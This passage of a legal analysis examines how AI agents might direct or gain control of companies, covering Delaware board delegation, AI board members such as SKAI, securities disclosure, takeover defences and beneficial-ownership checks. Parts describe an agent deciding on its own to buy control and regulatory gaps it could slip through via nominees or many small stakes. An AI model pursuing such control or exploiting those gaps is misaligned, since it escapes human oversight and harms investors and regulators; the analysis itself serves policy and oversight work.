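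A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) objects that section 122(18) seems to let a corporation give board-level discretion to someone who is not on the board and has no duty to consider the company's long-term interests. The objection is about human investors, but it applies with more force to an AI agent, which cannot owe duties to anyone.

### Moving the board's powers elsewhere

A charter can take more power from the board than a contract can. Section 141(a) lets a charter transfer the board's powers to another "person or persons". That wording excludes an AI agent but seems to include an LLC, whose manager might be bound to follow an AI agent's instructions. The corporation would still have human directors, but they would have little left to decide.

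Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, infers from *Moelis* that a charter can restrict even a board's central powers and adjust the directors' duties to match. The stockholder in that case had argued that some core powers must stay with the board, and that anyone who takes over the board's powers must also take on its fiduciary duties. The Supreme Court accepted neither argument. However, *Moelis* concerned vetoes and promises about board seats, so it is weaker authority for handing the entire management to an outside company.

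Laster also notes that a charter can never be completely unamendable, though it can require a particular stockholder's consent to any change. A founder could therefore make an AI agent's role difficult to remove but not permanent.

In a small corporation that elects to be a "close corporation," the majority stockholders can also agree among themselves to restrict the board. Under section 350 of the corporation statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, they take on the directors' liability for the decisions they control. Section 351 lets the charter have the stockholders manage the corporation without a board. An LLC that follows an AI agent's instructions could be one of those stockholders, but the statute generally treats stockholders who manage a close corporation as its directors, so it is doubtful whether a company could fill that role.

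### AI systems with a place in the boardroom

Several organisations have announced that an AI system has joined their board or management. Most of these systems have no vote.

| System | Organisation | Year | Position | Board vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | Deep Knowledge Ventures, Hong Kong | 2014 | Publicised as a director, but only an observer | No |
| Tang Yu | A subsidiary of NetDragon, China | 2022 | Rotating chief executive | Not a board position |
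| Aiden Insight | International Holding Company (IHC), Abu Dhabi | 2024 | Board observer | No |
| Alice Ing | Real Estate Institute of New South Wales | 2024 | Adviser to the board | No |
| SKAI | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan | 2025 | "Digital independent member" of the board | Yes, according to the fund |

Bell describes several of these appointments and suspects that some were meant to attract attention. VITAL was an algorithm for assessing biotechnology investments and would not count as AI by today's standards.

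Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence Board Observer appointed by International Holding Board of Directors* describes Aiden Insight's role at IHC, a large investment group, as a "non-voting board observer position". The directors can ignore anything it recommends. At its first meeting, on 6 May 2024, Aiden presented an analysis of the company's performance and suggested ways to raise revenue and cut costs, according to IHC (2024). Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025) reports that an upgraded version, which runs on the company's own premises, was still an observer in May 2025.

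SKAI is the most ambitious case. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented it to the country's president in October 2025 as a board member "with voting rights". The system analyses the fund's rules and its board decisions since 2008 (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). It took part in a board meeting chaired by the prime minister later in October, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). SKAI can vote on strategic and financial matters, according to Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025).

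The legal basis for this vote is unclear. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies has limited board membership to natural persons, so SKAI would need an exception or a change in the law to be a director in the ordinary sense. Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt.

SKAI's practical influence may not depend on whether its vote counts. The fund's sole shareholder chooses its directors, and the board had seven human members in April 2025, according to KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). One extra vote would matter only when they were almost evenly divided. The shareholder could also tell the directors to take SKAI's advice seriously, even if SKAI had no valid vote.

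An AI agent's vote would not count on a Delaware corporation's board. If four directors split evenly and used the agent's vote to break the tie, their resolution would fail, because it needs a majority of the directors present. A fifth human director who agreed with the agent could lawfully break the tie, provided she had made up her own mind.

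## Buying control of a listed company

An AI agent that cannot persuade a corporation's directors could try to replace them by having people or companies buy enough shares to win the next board election. In a listed company, this can take much less than half of the shares because many stockholders never vote. American law generally allows such purchases but imposes new duties as the stake grows. Almost all of these duties fall on a "person", so applying them requires identifying a person or company behind the agent.

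### Who counts as the beneficial owner

The disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, apply to a share's beneficial owner, regardless of whose name is on the stock ledger. The eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner* defines a beneficial owner as "any person" who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, or to direct someone else to do so, so one share can have several beneficial owners.

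Suppose Dana, now rich, gives an AI agent her brokerage login and stops looking at the account. She is still the beneficial owner of its shares. The rule treats a person as the beneficial owner of any shares she could gain power over within 60 days, including by revoking a "discretionary account, or similar arrangement", and Dana can cut off the agent's access in a minute by changing her password.

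The company that supplies the agent could also be a beneficial owner if its staff can tell the agent how to vote customers' shares. It would then have to count all those customers' shares together, and could pass a reporting threshold even if no single customer did. A supplier whose customers set the agent's goals has a good argument that it cannot direct the votes.

The rule also covers anyone who uses a trust, a proxy or any other "contract, arrangement, or device" to avoid beneficial ownership as part of a plan to evade disclosure. It would probably cover a person who set up an AI agent for this purpose.

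### Disclosure above 5 percent

Under section 13(d) of the *Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must normally file a public statement. The full version, Schedule 13D, is due within five business days, as Boch and May (2023) explain in *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*. The deadline used to be ten calendar days.

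The section, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 13—Periodical and Other Reports*, requires the filer to identify everyone "by whom or on whose behalf" the shares are bought. The filer must also disclose the source of the money, any contracts concerning the shares and, if the aim is control, any plans to merge, liquidate or restructure the company. After a material change, the filer has two business days to amend the statement, and the eCFR's *Filing of amendments to Schedules 13D or 13G* treats any purchase or sale of 1 percent of the class as material. If an agent trades heavily, the filer could have to amend the statement every few days.

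None of this expressly requires a filer to mention AI. But if Dana had agreed with Raj that both would vote as an agent recommends, she would have to disclose the agreement. Her statement might also be misleading if it omitted that software chooses the company's next directors.

A passive investor with a stake below 20 percent can file the shorter Schedule 13G instead, as long as the shares are held with neither the purpose nor the effect of changing or influencing control. An AI agent's actions could make its owner ineligible. Dana may have told her agent only to earn a good return, and the agent may work out that replacing the chief executive would raise the share price. Once it starts campaigning in her name, she would struggle to argue that her shares don't have the effect of influencing control, even if that was never her purpose. She would then have five business days to file a Schedule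 13D.

### When separate buyers form a group

If two or more persons act together to acquire, hold or dispose of a company's shares, the statute treats them as one person and adds up their holdings, even if they buy no new shares. In *GAF Corp. v. Milstein* (1971), described in the journal comment *Federal Securities Regulation*, members of a family had allegedly pooled their existing shares to gain control of a company. A federal appeals court reversed the dismissal of the company's claim that they should have filed when they formed the group.

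Investors disagree about how much coordination makes a group. Under the SEC's 2023 guidance, investors can form a group without an express agreement. Similar purchases do not prove a group exists by themselves, but they can be part of the evidence. *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026), a letter from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, asks the SEC to require proof of a "meeting of the minds". The Committee, a research organisation whose members come largely from finance, business and law, argues that fund managers now avoid talking to activist investors because a regulator might later treat investors who decided independently as a group.

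Under the guidance, as reproduced in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Group Formation Risks for Institutional Investors* (2026), stockholders do not form a group merely by exchanging views about a company, meeting its managers or jointly submitting a non-binding proposal. But courts will infer a group from enough circumstantial evidence. In *Augenbaum v. Anson*, a federal court in New York let a claim proceed against several investors in Genius Brands, who had allegedly sold about $500 million of its shares. The investors had discussed draft terms through a broker and knew of one another's plans before they bought.

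The Committee's argument works well for two fund managers who read the same financial statements and reach the same view. It is less convincing when one AI agent runs two investment accounts, because its decisions for them are not independent even if the owners have never spoken. But if two funds license the same model and run separate copies, they may buy the same shares without any coordination, and treating them as a group would be excessive. Group treatment should probably depend on whether information about one account affects decisions in the other.

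### Insider rules above 10 percent

A beneficial owner of more than 10 percent becomes an insider under section 16 of the Exchange Act. An insider must report the holding on Form 3 within ten days and most later trades on Form 4 within two business days. If a group passes 10 percent, every member becomes an insider, however small that member's own stake.

Insiders must also hand over to the company any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months, in either order and whatever their motives. Courts match the lowest purchase prices with the highest sale prices and ignore the losses, which is harsh on frequent traders. Suppose Dana holds 12 percent of a company, and within a few weeks her agent makes four trades of 100,000 shares each: it buys at $22, sells at $21, buys at $18 and sells at $19. She has broken even, but a court would match the $21 sale with the $18 purchase, and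 she would owe the company $300,000.

An owner could instruct the agent not to reverse a trade for six months. If Dana and Raj formed a group without realising it, neither would know the instruction was necessary.

### Premerger notification

Antitrust law can stop a purchase before it happens. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to some large acquisitions to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. They must then wait, usually 30 days, before completing the deal, as Illinois Lawyer Now's *New Federal Premerger Filing Thresholds Set* (2026) explains. The Act covers share purchases on a stock exchange as well as negotiated mergers.

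Since 17 February 2026, the Hart-Scott-Rodino filing duty has applied to holdings worth more than $133.9 million, according to Saul Ewing's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 Hart-Scott-Rodino Threshold Increases* (2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026) gives a higher threshold of $535.5 million, below which the duty generally applies only if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. An investor is exempt if it holds no more than 10 percent of the company and does not intend to influence its business decisions.

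An AI agent's users can avoid the premerger rules more easily than the securities rules, because the premerger rules combine two companies' holdings only if the same person controls both. Control normally means owning at least half of a company or having the contractual power to appoint at least half of its directors, so two companies' holdings are not normally combined just because both follow the same agent's advice. A newly formed company that nobody controls may also fall below the size test, because the cash it will spend on the shares does not count towards its assets.

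When the duty does apply, the buyer has to tell the target about the purchase beforehand. An individual must also certify the form, so an AI agent could not complete the process without a human.

### Tender offers

A buyer who wants a large stake quickly can make a tender offer, a public invitation to stockholders to sell their shares at a stated price. If the offer would take its stake above 5 percent, the buyer must file a Schedule TO, which identifies the bidder and its financing. The offer must normally stay open for at least 20 business days, and the buyer must pay every stockholder who accepts the highest price it pays any of them.

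The statute does not define a tender offer, and buying shares on an exchange is usually not one. In 1985, the British company Hanson Trust dropped its bid for SCM, an American conglomerate, and within hours bought about 25 percent of SCM's shares through purchases from five holders and a single market trade. A federal appeals court held that this was not a tender offer. An agent that wrote to 5,000 stockholders offering a premium until Friday would more likely be making a tender offer, because courts look for widespread solicitation, fixed terms and pressure to decide quickly.

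In the United States, buying a large stake in a company does not by itself oblige the buyer to bid for the rest. In Britain, a buyer who reaches 30 percent of the votes, alone or with others acting in concert, must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares. Buying control gradually through several companies is therefore more expensive in Britain if the authorities can link the buyers.

### The company's own defences

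The target's board can adopt a poison pill without waiting for a regulator. This plan lets every stockholder except the hostile buyer buy new shares at a discount if the buyer's stake passes a set threshold, often between 10 and 20 percent. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the device in *Moran v. Household International* (1985).

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and a buyer with 15 million triggers a pill that gives everyone else one free share for each one they hold. The others now have 170 million shares, and the buyer's stake falls from 15 percent to about 8 percent. If the company is worth $2 billion, the buyer has lost about $138 million. Few buyers knowingly trigger a pill, though one did at the software company Selectica in 2008 and had its stake cut roughly in half.

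A poison pill's reach depends on how it defines the buyer. Some pills borrow the SEC's definition of beneficial ownership (IR Impact, *How changing beneficial ownership reporting may impact activism*, 2022), so they have the same weakness when several companies follow one AI agent. A board could write a broader pill that adds together all shares whose votes the same agent directs. But in 2021 the Court of Chancery struck down a pill at the Williams Companies that had a 5 percent trigger and treated investors as a single buyer if they knowingly acted in parallel. The board had adopted that pill against a hypothetical threat. A board would have a better case if it could show that one agent was actually building a stake through several companies.

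Section 203 of Delaware's corporation statute applies without any action by the board. For three years after a stockholder reaches 15 percent ownership, it prevents that stockholder from merging with the company or buying a large part of its assets. The restriction does not apply if the board approved the deal or the share purchase in advance, if the buyer reached 85 percent in the same transaction that took it past 15, or if the board and two-thirds of the other shares later approve the deal. Companies can also opt out.

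Section 203 counts shares held under an "agreement, arrangement or understanding" about buying or voting them, but it does not stop a 15 percent holder from voting or electing new directors. An AI agent could therefore largely ignore it if its users wanted to run the company rather than merge it into another.

### Foreign buyers and regulated companies

Some purchases need official approval regardless of the board's view. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that would give a foreign person control of an American business, as well as some smaller investments in businesses with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data. Most filings are voluntary, but some must be made at least 30 days before completion. The president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell.

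Under CFIUS rules, a "foreign person" includes an American company that foreigners control. Suppose a Delaware LLC with American owners has promised to follow the decisions of an AI agent that a Singapore company operates. If the Singapore company can change the agent's instructions, CFIUS could conclude that it controls the LLC, even though it owns none of it. Who can direct the agent now would matter much more than where the model was trained.

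Banks and insurers are harder to buy. A buyer generally needs clearance from a federal banking regulator before acquiring 25 percent of a bank's voting shares, and regulators usually presume control from 10 percent if the bank is listed. They treat investors as acting in concert if they knowingly participate in "parallel action", even without an express agreement. This definition comes closer than the securities rules to covering investors who knowingly let one agent coordinate their purchases. State insurance regulators also presume control at 10 percent. Other sectors have their own limits. For example, foreign citizens may hold no more than a quarter of an American airline's votes, and the Federal Communications Commission must approve a change in control of a broadcaster.

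These approvals are a stronger check than disclosure because the buyer has to obtain them before taking control. The regulators examine the finances, experience and integrity of the people who would be in charge. An applicant who planned to let an AI agent direct an insurer would have to either admit it and face difficult questions or give the regulator false information.

### An example: stakes of 3 and 2.5 percent

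Suppose a listed Delaware company has 100 million shares worth $20 each, or $2 billion in total. Alder LLC holds 3 percent, worth $60 million, and Birch LLC holds 2.5 percent, worth $50 million. The same AI agent decides what both LLCs buy and how they vote. Neither has reached 5 percent, but together they hold 5.5 percent.

If Dana owns and manages both LLCs, she is the beneficial owner of all the shares, so nobody needs to prove that a group exists. She must file a Schedule 13D within five business days of passing 5 percent. She and the LLCs can file it jointly, in which case she signs for herself and both companies.

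If Dana owns Alder, Raj owns Birch and they have agreed to let the agent coordinate their purchases, they are a group. Both owners and both LLCs must report, jointly or separately, and an authorised person signs for each. The agent does not sign in any of these cases. Hodgson Russ' *SEC Reporting Obligations under Section 13 of the Exchange Act* explains that the schedules require each reporting person's citizenship or place of organisation, which software does not have.

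The answer is uncertain if Dana and Raj have never met and only hired the same agent. Similar trades would not prove an agreement. But the agent might delay Birch's purchases so that Alder can buy first, or two copies of it might exchange messages and settle on the same board candidates. Since two programs can form a contract that binds their users, a court could reason that Alder and Birch had agreed to act together. Dana and Raj might then have missed the filing deadline before either knew the group existed. No court appears to have decided such a case.

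The table shows what happens as the combined stake grows, assuming Dana owns both LLCs, intends to influence the company and meets the premerger size test.

| Combined stake | Value | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | $100 million | Dana files Schedule 13D within five business days |
| About 6.7% | $133.9 million | She must notify the antitrust agencies and wait before buying more |
| More than 10% | $200 million | She files insider reports and owes the company any short-swing profits |
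| About 13.4% | $267.8 million | She needs a further premerger notification |
| 15% | $300 million | Section 203 restricts mergers with the company for three years, and many poison pills would already have taken effect |

If Dana and Raj are instead a group of separate owners, the securities thresholds still apply to their combined stake, but the premerger thresholds apply to each owner's stake. If they hold 10 percent between them, for example, each could hold $100 million of shares without notifying the antitrust agencies.

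### When no human directs the purchases

The hardest case is an agent that decides on its own to buy control. The Exchange Act's definition of a "person", in the Federal Reserve's *Section 3—Definitions and Application*, covers only a human being, a company, or a government or part of one. It takes the meaning of "company" from the Investment Company Act, which in the U.S. Code lists corporations, partnerships, associations, trusts, funds and "any organized group of persons". An AI agent is none of these, and several agents working together are not an organised group of persons.

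An agent that buys through an LLC is still subject to the rules, because the LLC is a company. Even a zero-member LLC of the kind Bayern proposes, if it validly existed, would have to file a Schedule 13D above 5 percent. In practice, it would need to find a person willing to manage its filing account, because since September 2025 the SEC's electronic filing system has required every filer to authorise individual people to do so. If the LLC filed nothing, the SEC could sue it and seek penalties from its assets, but there would be no owner or human manager to pursue.

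An agent that used no company, perhaps by controlling the private keys to tokenised shares, would be harder to fit within the definition. The best argument for covering it relies on the word "fund". In *Prudential Insurance Co. v. SEC* (1964), a federal appeals court held that a pool of investors' money inside an insurance company was a fund, and therefore a company, even though it was not a separate legal entity. A pool of assets under an agent's control might qualify on the same reasoning. But Prudential's fund had human investors to protect and an insurer responsible for it, and the agent's pool might have neither.

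The more realistic gap involves shares that people own. Suppose thirty unconnected investors each hold 1 percent of a company and let the same agent vote their shares. The agent in practice controls 30 percent of the votes, which is probably enough to decide a contested election. A human fund manager with that control would have to report the whole 30 percent. But the agent is software, so it is not a beneficial owner, and each investor is well below the 5 percent reporting threshold. Someone has to file only if the agent's supplier can direct the votes or the investors have formed a group. The SEC could close most of this gap by treating whoever operates such an agent as having voting power over the shares it votes.

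### Detection and penalties

The disclosure system depends mostly on buyers to report themselves. The SEC has used data analysis to find late filers, and in September 2024 it announced settlements with 23 people and companies, with penalties from $10,000 to $750,000. A group that has filed nothing is much harder to find. If Alder and Birch use different brokers, each broker sees only half of the combined stake, and an investigator can see the link only after obtaining records from both.

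Investment managers must also report their holdings every quarter if they have discretion over at least $100 million of listed shares. A firm that managed both LLCs' accounts would pass this threshold with $110 million, though neither LLC's holdings would reach it alone. An AI agent may leave better evidence than human conspirators, because its messages and reasoning are often stored in logs. Those logs help only if someone has kept them and an investigator knows where to look.

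The penalties for late disclosure can be small compared with the gain. The SEC sued Elon Musk in January 2025, alleging that he disclosed his Twitter stake late and saved at least $150 million on the shares he bought in the meantime. Failing to make a premerger filing can be more expensive. The maximum penalty was $53,088 a day in January 2026 and was expected to rise, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*. At that rate, a buyer who filed 100 days late could owe about $5.3 million.

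American courts rarely take away an undisclosed buyer's votes. In a dispute over the railway company CSX, a federal judge found in 2008 that two investment funds had formed a group and disclosed it late. The funds could still vote their shares, because the other stockholders had received the correct information in time for the meeting. Many state insurance laws are stricter and prohibit anyone from voting shares they acquired without the required approval.

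Other countries suspend voting rights more readily. In Germany, an investor who fails to report a large holding generally cannot vote the shares until it reports, and the suspension can last six months longer if the failure was deliberate or grossly negligent. In Britain, a listed company can ask anyone it believes has an interest in its shares to say who else has one. If they don't answer, a court can freeze the shares, which prevents anyone from voting or transferring them. If an AI agent acted through nominees who did not answer, the company could seek a freeze without proving who was behind them.

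## Identity checks by registries, banks and tax authorities

A regulator can link two companies that follow the same AI agent only if it can find out who is behind each one. In the United States, that information comes mainly from the tax authority and the banks. The state that creates a company usually collects very little of it, and the federal government has exempted almost all companies from a law that required them to report their owners.

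Most of these checks produce the name of at least one human. Some require the name of someone who controls the company, while others accept anyone with a suitable title. None requires a company to disclose that software makes its decisions.

### State filings and registered agents

Suppose Dana sets up a Delaware LLC and lets her AI agent prepare the paperwork. The certificate of formation gives the LLC's name, its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent, who accepts legal papers for it. The AI agent can fill in the certificate but cannot sign it; an "authorized person" must do that. The signer can be a company and does not have to be a member or manager of the LLC, so Dana's name need not appear on the certificate.

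The registered agent can be a company too, and many founders hire one that represents thousands of businesses. Delaware requires the LLC to give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who will receive messages. The state requires no other human being at this stage. The contact can be an employee or anyone else the LLC designates, and the registered agent keeps the details instead of publishing them.

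A Delaware corporation discloses slightly more, because its annual report lists its directors, who must be human. Delaware LLCs do not file annual reports. Some other states ask for the names of an LLC's managers or members, but those can be companies.

U.S. states have traditionally done little to check what founders tell them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed all fifty states for a 2006 report and found that most did not collect ownership information when a company was formed. States also generally did not verify anyone's identity. Registered agents have no general federal duty to find out who owns their customers.

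### The tax authority's "responsible party"

Dana's LLC will probably need an employer identification number (EIN), which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to identify businesses. An LLC with one owner and no employees can sometimes use its owner's taxpayer number instead, but banks often ask for an EIN.

The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require every applicant except a government entity to name a natural person as its "responsible party", meaning the person who "ultimately owns or controls the entity". That person should be able, in practice, to direct the company and decide what happens to its money. According to the National Law Review, the responsible party could be another company until the IRS changed its instructions in December 2017.

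The IRS therefore asks for a human who controls the company. Under its *Responsible parties and nominees*, a nominee with little or no control over the company's assets cannot apply for an EIN or appear on the form as the responsible party. If Dana's friend Mei signed whatever the AI agent decided and had no other power, naming her would break this rule. Dana qualifies even if she never looks at the accounts, because she can dismiss the agent.

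The IRS application for an employer identification number (EIN) asks for the responsible party's name and taxpayer number, but not for evidence that this party controls the company. A foreigner who cannot get a taxpayer number can write "foreign" instead. The IRS issues only one EIN per responsible party per day, which would slow down an agent creating hundreds of companies in one person's name.

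The form is poorly suited to Bayern's zero-member LLC. A company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days, but after the founder withdraws, there may be nobody the company could truthfully name in her place. The form also asks how many members an LLC has. By default, the IRS ignores an LLC with one member for income tax purposes and treats one with two or more as a partnership, but the instructions give no default for an LLC with none. These problems would make it hard for the company to keep accurate tax records, though they would not dissolve it.

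### Opening a bank account

The bank's check is usually the most demanding. Under the Customer Due Diligence Rule, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) adopted in 2016, banks must identify two kinds of beneficial owner when a company opens an account:

- every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of the company
- one individual with significant responsibility for controlling, managing or directing it, such as a chief executive or another senior manager

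Unlike in securities law, a "beneficial owner" here is always a human being.

If Dana owns 60 percent of the LLC, Raj owns 40 percent and Dana manages it, the bank will identify both of them as owners and Dana as the controlling individual. If five investors own 20 percent each, the bank does not have to identify any of them as an owner, but it still has to identify one controlling individual. Bayern's zero-member LLC would have no owners to list, but it would also need a human as its controlling individual, so it could struggle to open a bank account even if a court accepted that it existed.

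The controlling individual does not have to be the person who makes the decisions. If Mei is the LLC's president, holding that office would normally qualify her, even if she follows the AI agent's advice on everything. Naming her would be harder to justify if she had a title but no real responsibility.

Banks must verify the identities of the people named. But a bank can generally rely on the customer's own account of who owns and controls the company, unless it knows something that casts doubt on it. If Dana says the company is hers, the bank checks her identity but mostly takes her word about the ownership, though lying to the bank is a federal crime.

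The same rule covers securities brokers. If Dana owned both Alder LLC and Birch LLC, the two companies from the takeover example, each company's broker should have her name on file, and an investigator could use it to link the companies. If Dana owned one and Raj the other, the brokers' records would not show that both companies took instructions from the same agent.

An AI agent could also take over after the account is open. Banks monitor accounts for suspicious activity and must update their information when they learn of a relevant change, but an agent that pays ordinary suppliers may not look suspicious. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal from November that would make an existing exemption permanent, so that banks need not ask for the same ownership information every time a customer opens another account. The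 law firm welcomes this because asking again yields little useful information. That is probably true of most customers, but the exemption removes one occasion on which a company would have to report a change in its controlling individual. The proposal also covers taxpayer numbers and immigration status, which help identify an owner but do not show whether she controls the company. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

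### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to fill the gap left by state filings. The act required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, whose database would be open to law enforcement but not to the public. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and applied to about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Large operating companies, banks and several other categories were exempt.

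The Act came closer than the bank rule to identifying who actually runs a company. It defined a beneficial owner as any individual who owned at least 25 percent of a company or exercised "substantial control" over it, and it did not limit a company to one controller. FinCEN's rule extended substantial control to people with substantial influence over important decisions. In a company like Dana's, the AI agent might have had the most influence, but only individuals could be beneficial owners. Someone who wrote the agent's instructions could have qualified, even without owning shares or holding a job title.

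The Act does not count someone as a beneficial owner if she is acting as a nominee for "another individual", so if Mei held her shares for Dana, the company would have reported Dana. An AI agent is not an individual, so if Mei held the shares only for the agent, the exclusion would not have applied. The company would have correctly reported Mei as the owner, and investigators would have found nothing about the agent in the database.

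Lawsuits delayed the reporting requirement, and in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American citizens and domestic companies. Later that month, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Bisanz and colleagues explain that the requirement then covered only about 20,000 companies, all formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state. Those companies do not have to report owners who are US persons.

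FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. On 27 October, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the agency had no authority to exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, as Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports. They want the court to cancel the exemption and stop the deletion. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) reports that 99.9 percent of businesses are exempted, which is consistent with FinCEN's figures.

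The Corporate Transparency Act is still in force. The Supreme Court declined in October to hear two cases challenging it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. If the states win, domestic companies may have to report again. For now, Dana's LLC doesn't have to file anything with FinCEN, whether she or her AI agent runs it.

### New York's disclosure law

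New York passed its own LLC Transparency Act to make LLCs disclose their beneficial owners to the state. But the act borrowed its definitions from the federal law, so when FinCEN exempted domestic companies, the New York law's coverage narrowed too. The legislature passed a bill to separate the state definitions from the federal ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Governor's Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026) explains that the law now covers only LLCs formed in a foreign country and authorised to do business in New York.

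The campaign group Reinvent Albany, which supported the bill, says only 0.04 percent of LLCs in the United States are foreign (Reinvent Albany's *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026)). The law still requires disclosure of the humans who own or substantially control a company, but it applies to hardly any companies. A Delaware LLC can operate in New York without disclosing its owners under either law.

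### Britain's identity checks

Britain, by contrast, has required company directors since 18 November 2025 to verify their identity with Companies House, the national registry. They can do this through a government website or an authorised firm, and a new company cannot be formed until its directors have done so. "People with significant control" must also verify their identity, and those of a new company have 14 days from its formation to do it.

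Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines this second group broadly. It includes anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, anyone who can appoint or remove directors, and people who influence key decisions without formally owning anything. It gives the example of a relative who no longer runs a family business but still approves its major financial decisions. If Dana had given all her shares in a British company to her children but still set the AI agent's goals, she might well count as a PSC too.

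Under the British rules, a company must therefore name its human directors and any human who controls it, but there may be no such controller. The company can declare that nobody meets the test for control, which could be true if ten unconnected investors each owned 10 percent and the directors followed an AI agent they had chosen themselves. The register would then show the directors' verified names and no controller.

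The scheme also has a gap for companies that hold office or own shares in other companies. Miller (2025) reported in *Company directors to provide identity verification from November* that, when the scheme began, the government postponed checks on corporate directors and on the officers of corporate owners. Every British company needs at least one human director, so each must still have a person on the register.

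Compliance with Companies House identity checks rose late. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of people with significant control had verified their identity by the end of June 2026. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that by 11 November, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual filing, and another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement. The Insolvency Service announced its first prosecutions in September, in *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

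### European and international rules

The European Union already requires member states to keep registers of beneficial owners. From 10 July 2027, a new regulation will define beneficial owners uniformly as the human beings who own at least 25 percent of a company, directly or through other companies, or who control it by other means. Registries will get stronger powers to check what companies tell them, including by inspecting company premises.

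Two of the European rules matter particularly for AI-run companies. Nominee directors and shareholders will have to disclose that they are nominees and say whom they represent. If a company cannot identify any beneficial owner after trying everything it can, it must report this and give its senior managers' details separately, so that the register does not present a manager as the owner. A company that an AI agent actually controlled could therefore look unusual, which might prompt somebody to investigate.

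Much of this follows the standard set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes anti-money-laundering rules and assesses whether countries follow them. The FATF defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer. In 2022, it strengthened its standard on companies. Countries must now make companies keep accurate information about their beneficial owners and give authorities fast access to it through a register or an equally efficient alternative. Countries must also prevent people from misusing nominees, for example by making nominees disclose their status.

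When a bank checks a company under the FATF standard, it looks first for humans who own a controlling interest, then for any human who controls the company in another way. If it finds nobody, it identifies the senior manager, even if the check has not shown that this person controls the company.

| Check | Human being required | Must that person control the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware LLC formation | A contact for the registered agent | No |
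| IRS application for a tax number | One responsible party | Yes |
| American bank account | Owners of at least 25%, plus one controlling individual | A senior position is normally enough |
| Corporate Transparency Act | Non-US owners of at least 25% and non-US people with substantial control, for foreign companies only | Ownership or control |
| New York LLC law | Beneficial owners of foreign LLCs | Ownership or control |
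| British register | At least one director, plus anyone with significant control | Not the director |
| EU rules from July 2027 | Owners of at least 25% and anyone with control by other means | Ownership or control, but a company can report that it found nobody |
| FATF standard | The ultimate owner or controller | Yes, with a senior manager as the fallback |

### How well the checks work

In the best-known test of company formation, *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies without revealing their identities. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48 percent contained no request for proper identification, and 22 percent contained no request for any identity documents.

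Firms in traditional tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling firms about the international standard did not make them more likely to comply. The experiment is more than a decade old, and it measured whether firms asked for documents, not whether they would have spotted a false or misleading one. But the researchers dealt with firms only by email, so a firm that asked for no documents would have had little chance of noticing if software had written the messages.

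Governments' own assessments are not much more encouraging. In a 2022 review of 120 countries and territories, the FATF found that 52 percent had the laws and structures needed to identify and verify company owners, but only 9 percent were effective in practice. These figures are based on assessors' judgments of whole systems, so they do not measure the share of shell companies that escape detection.

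In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness analysed the British ownership register, which then published what companies submitted with little checking. It found around 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies between them. Identity checks should remove most of the entries listing young children as owners, but the five adults could still pass if they were real people using their real names.

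Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) says the checks have led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses. These numbers are small compared with the over 12 million verified appointments, and many of the corrections may have fixed ordinary mistakes. Companies House does not say how many nominees it has found.

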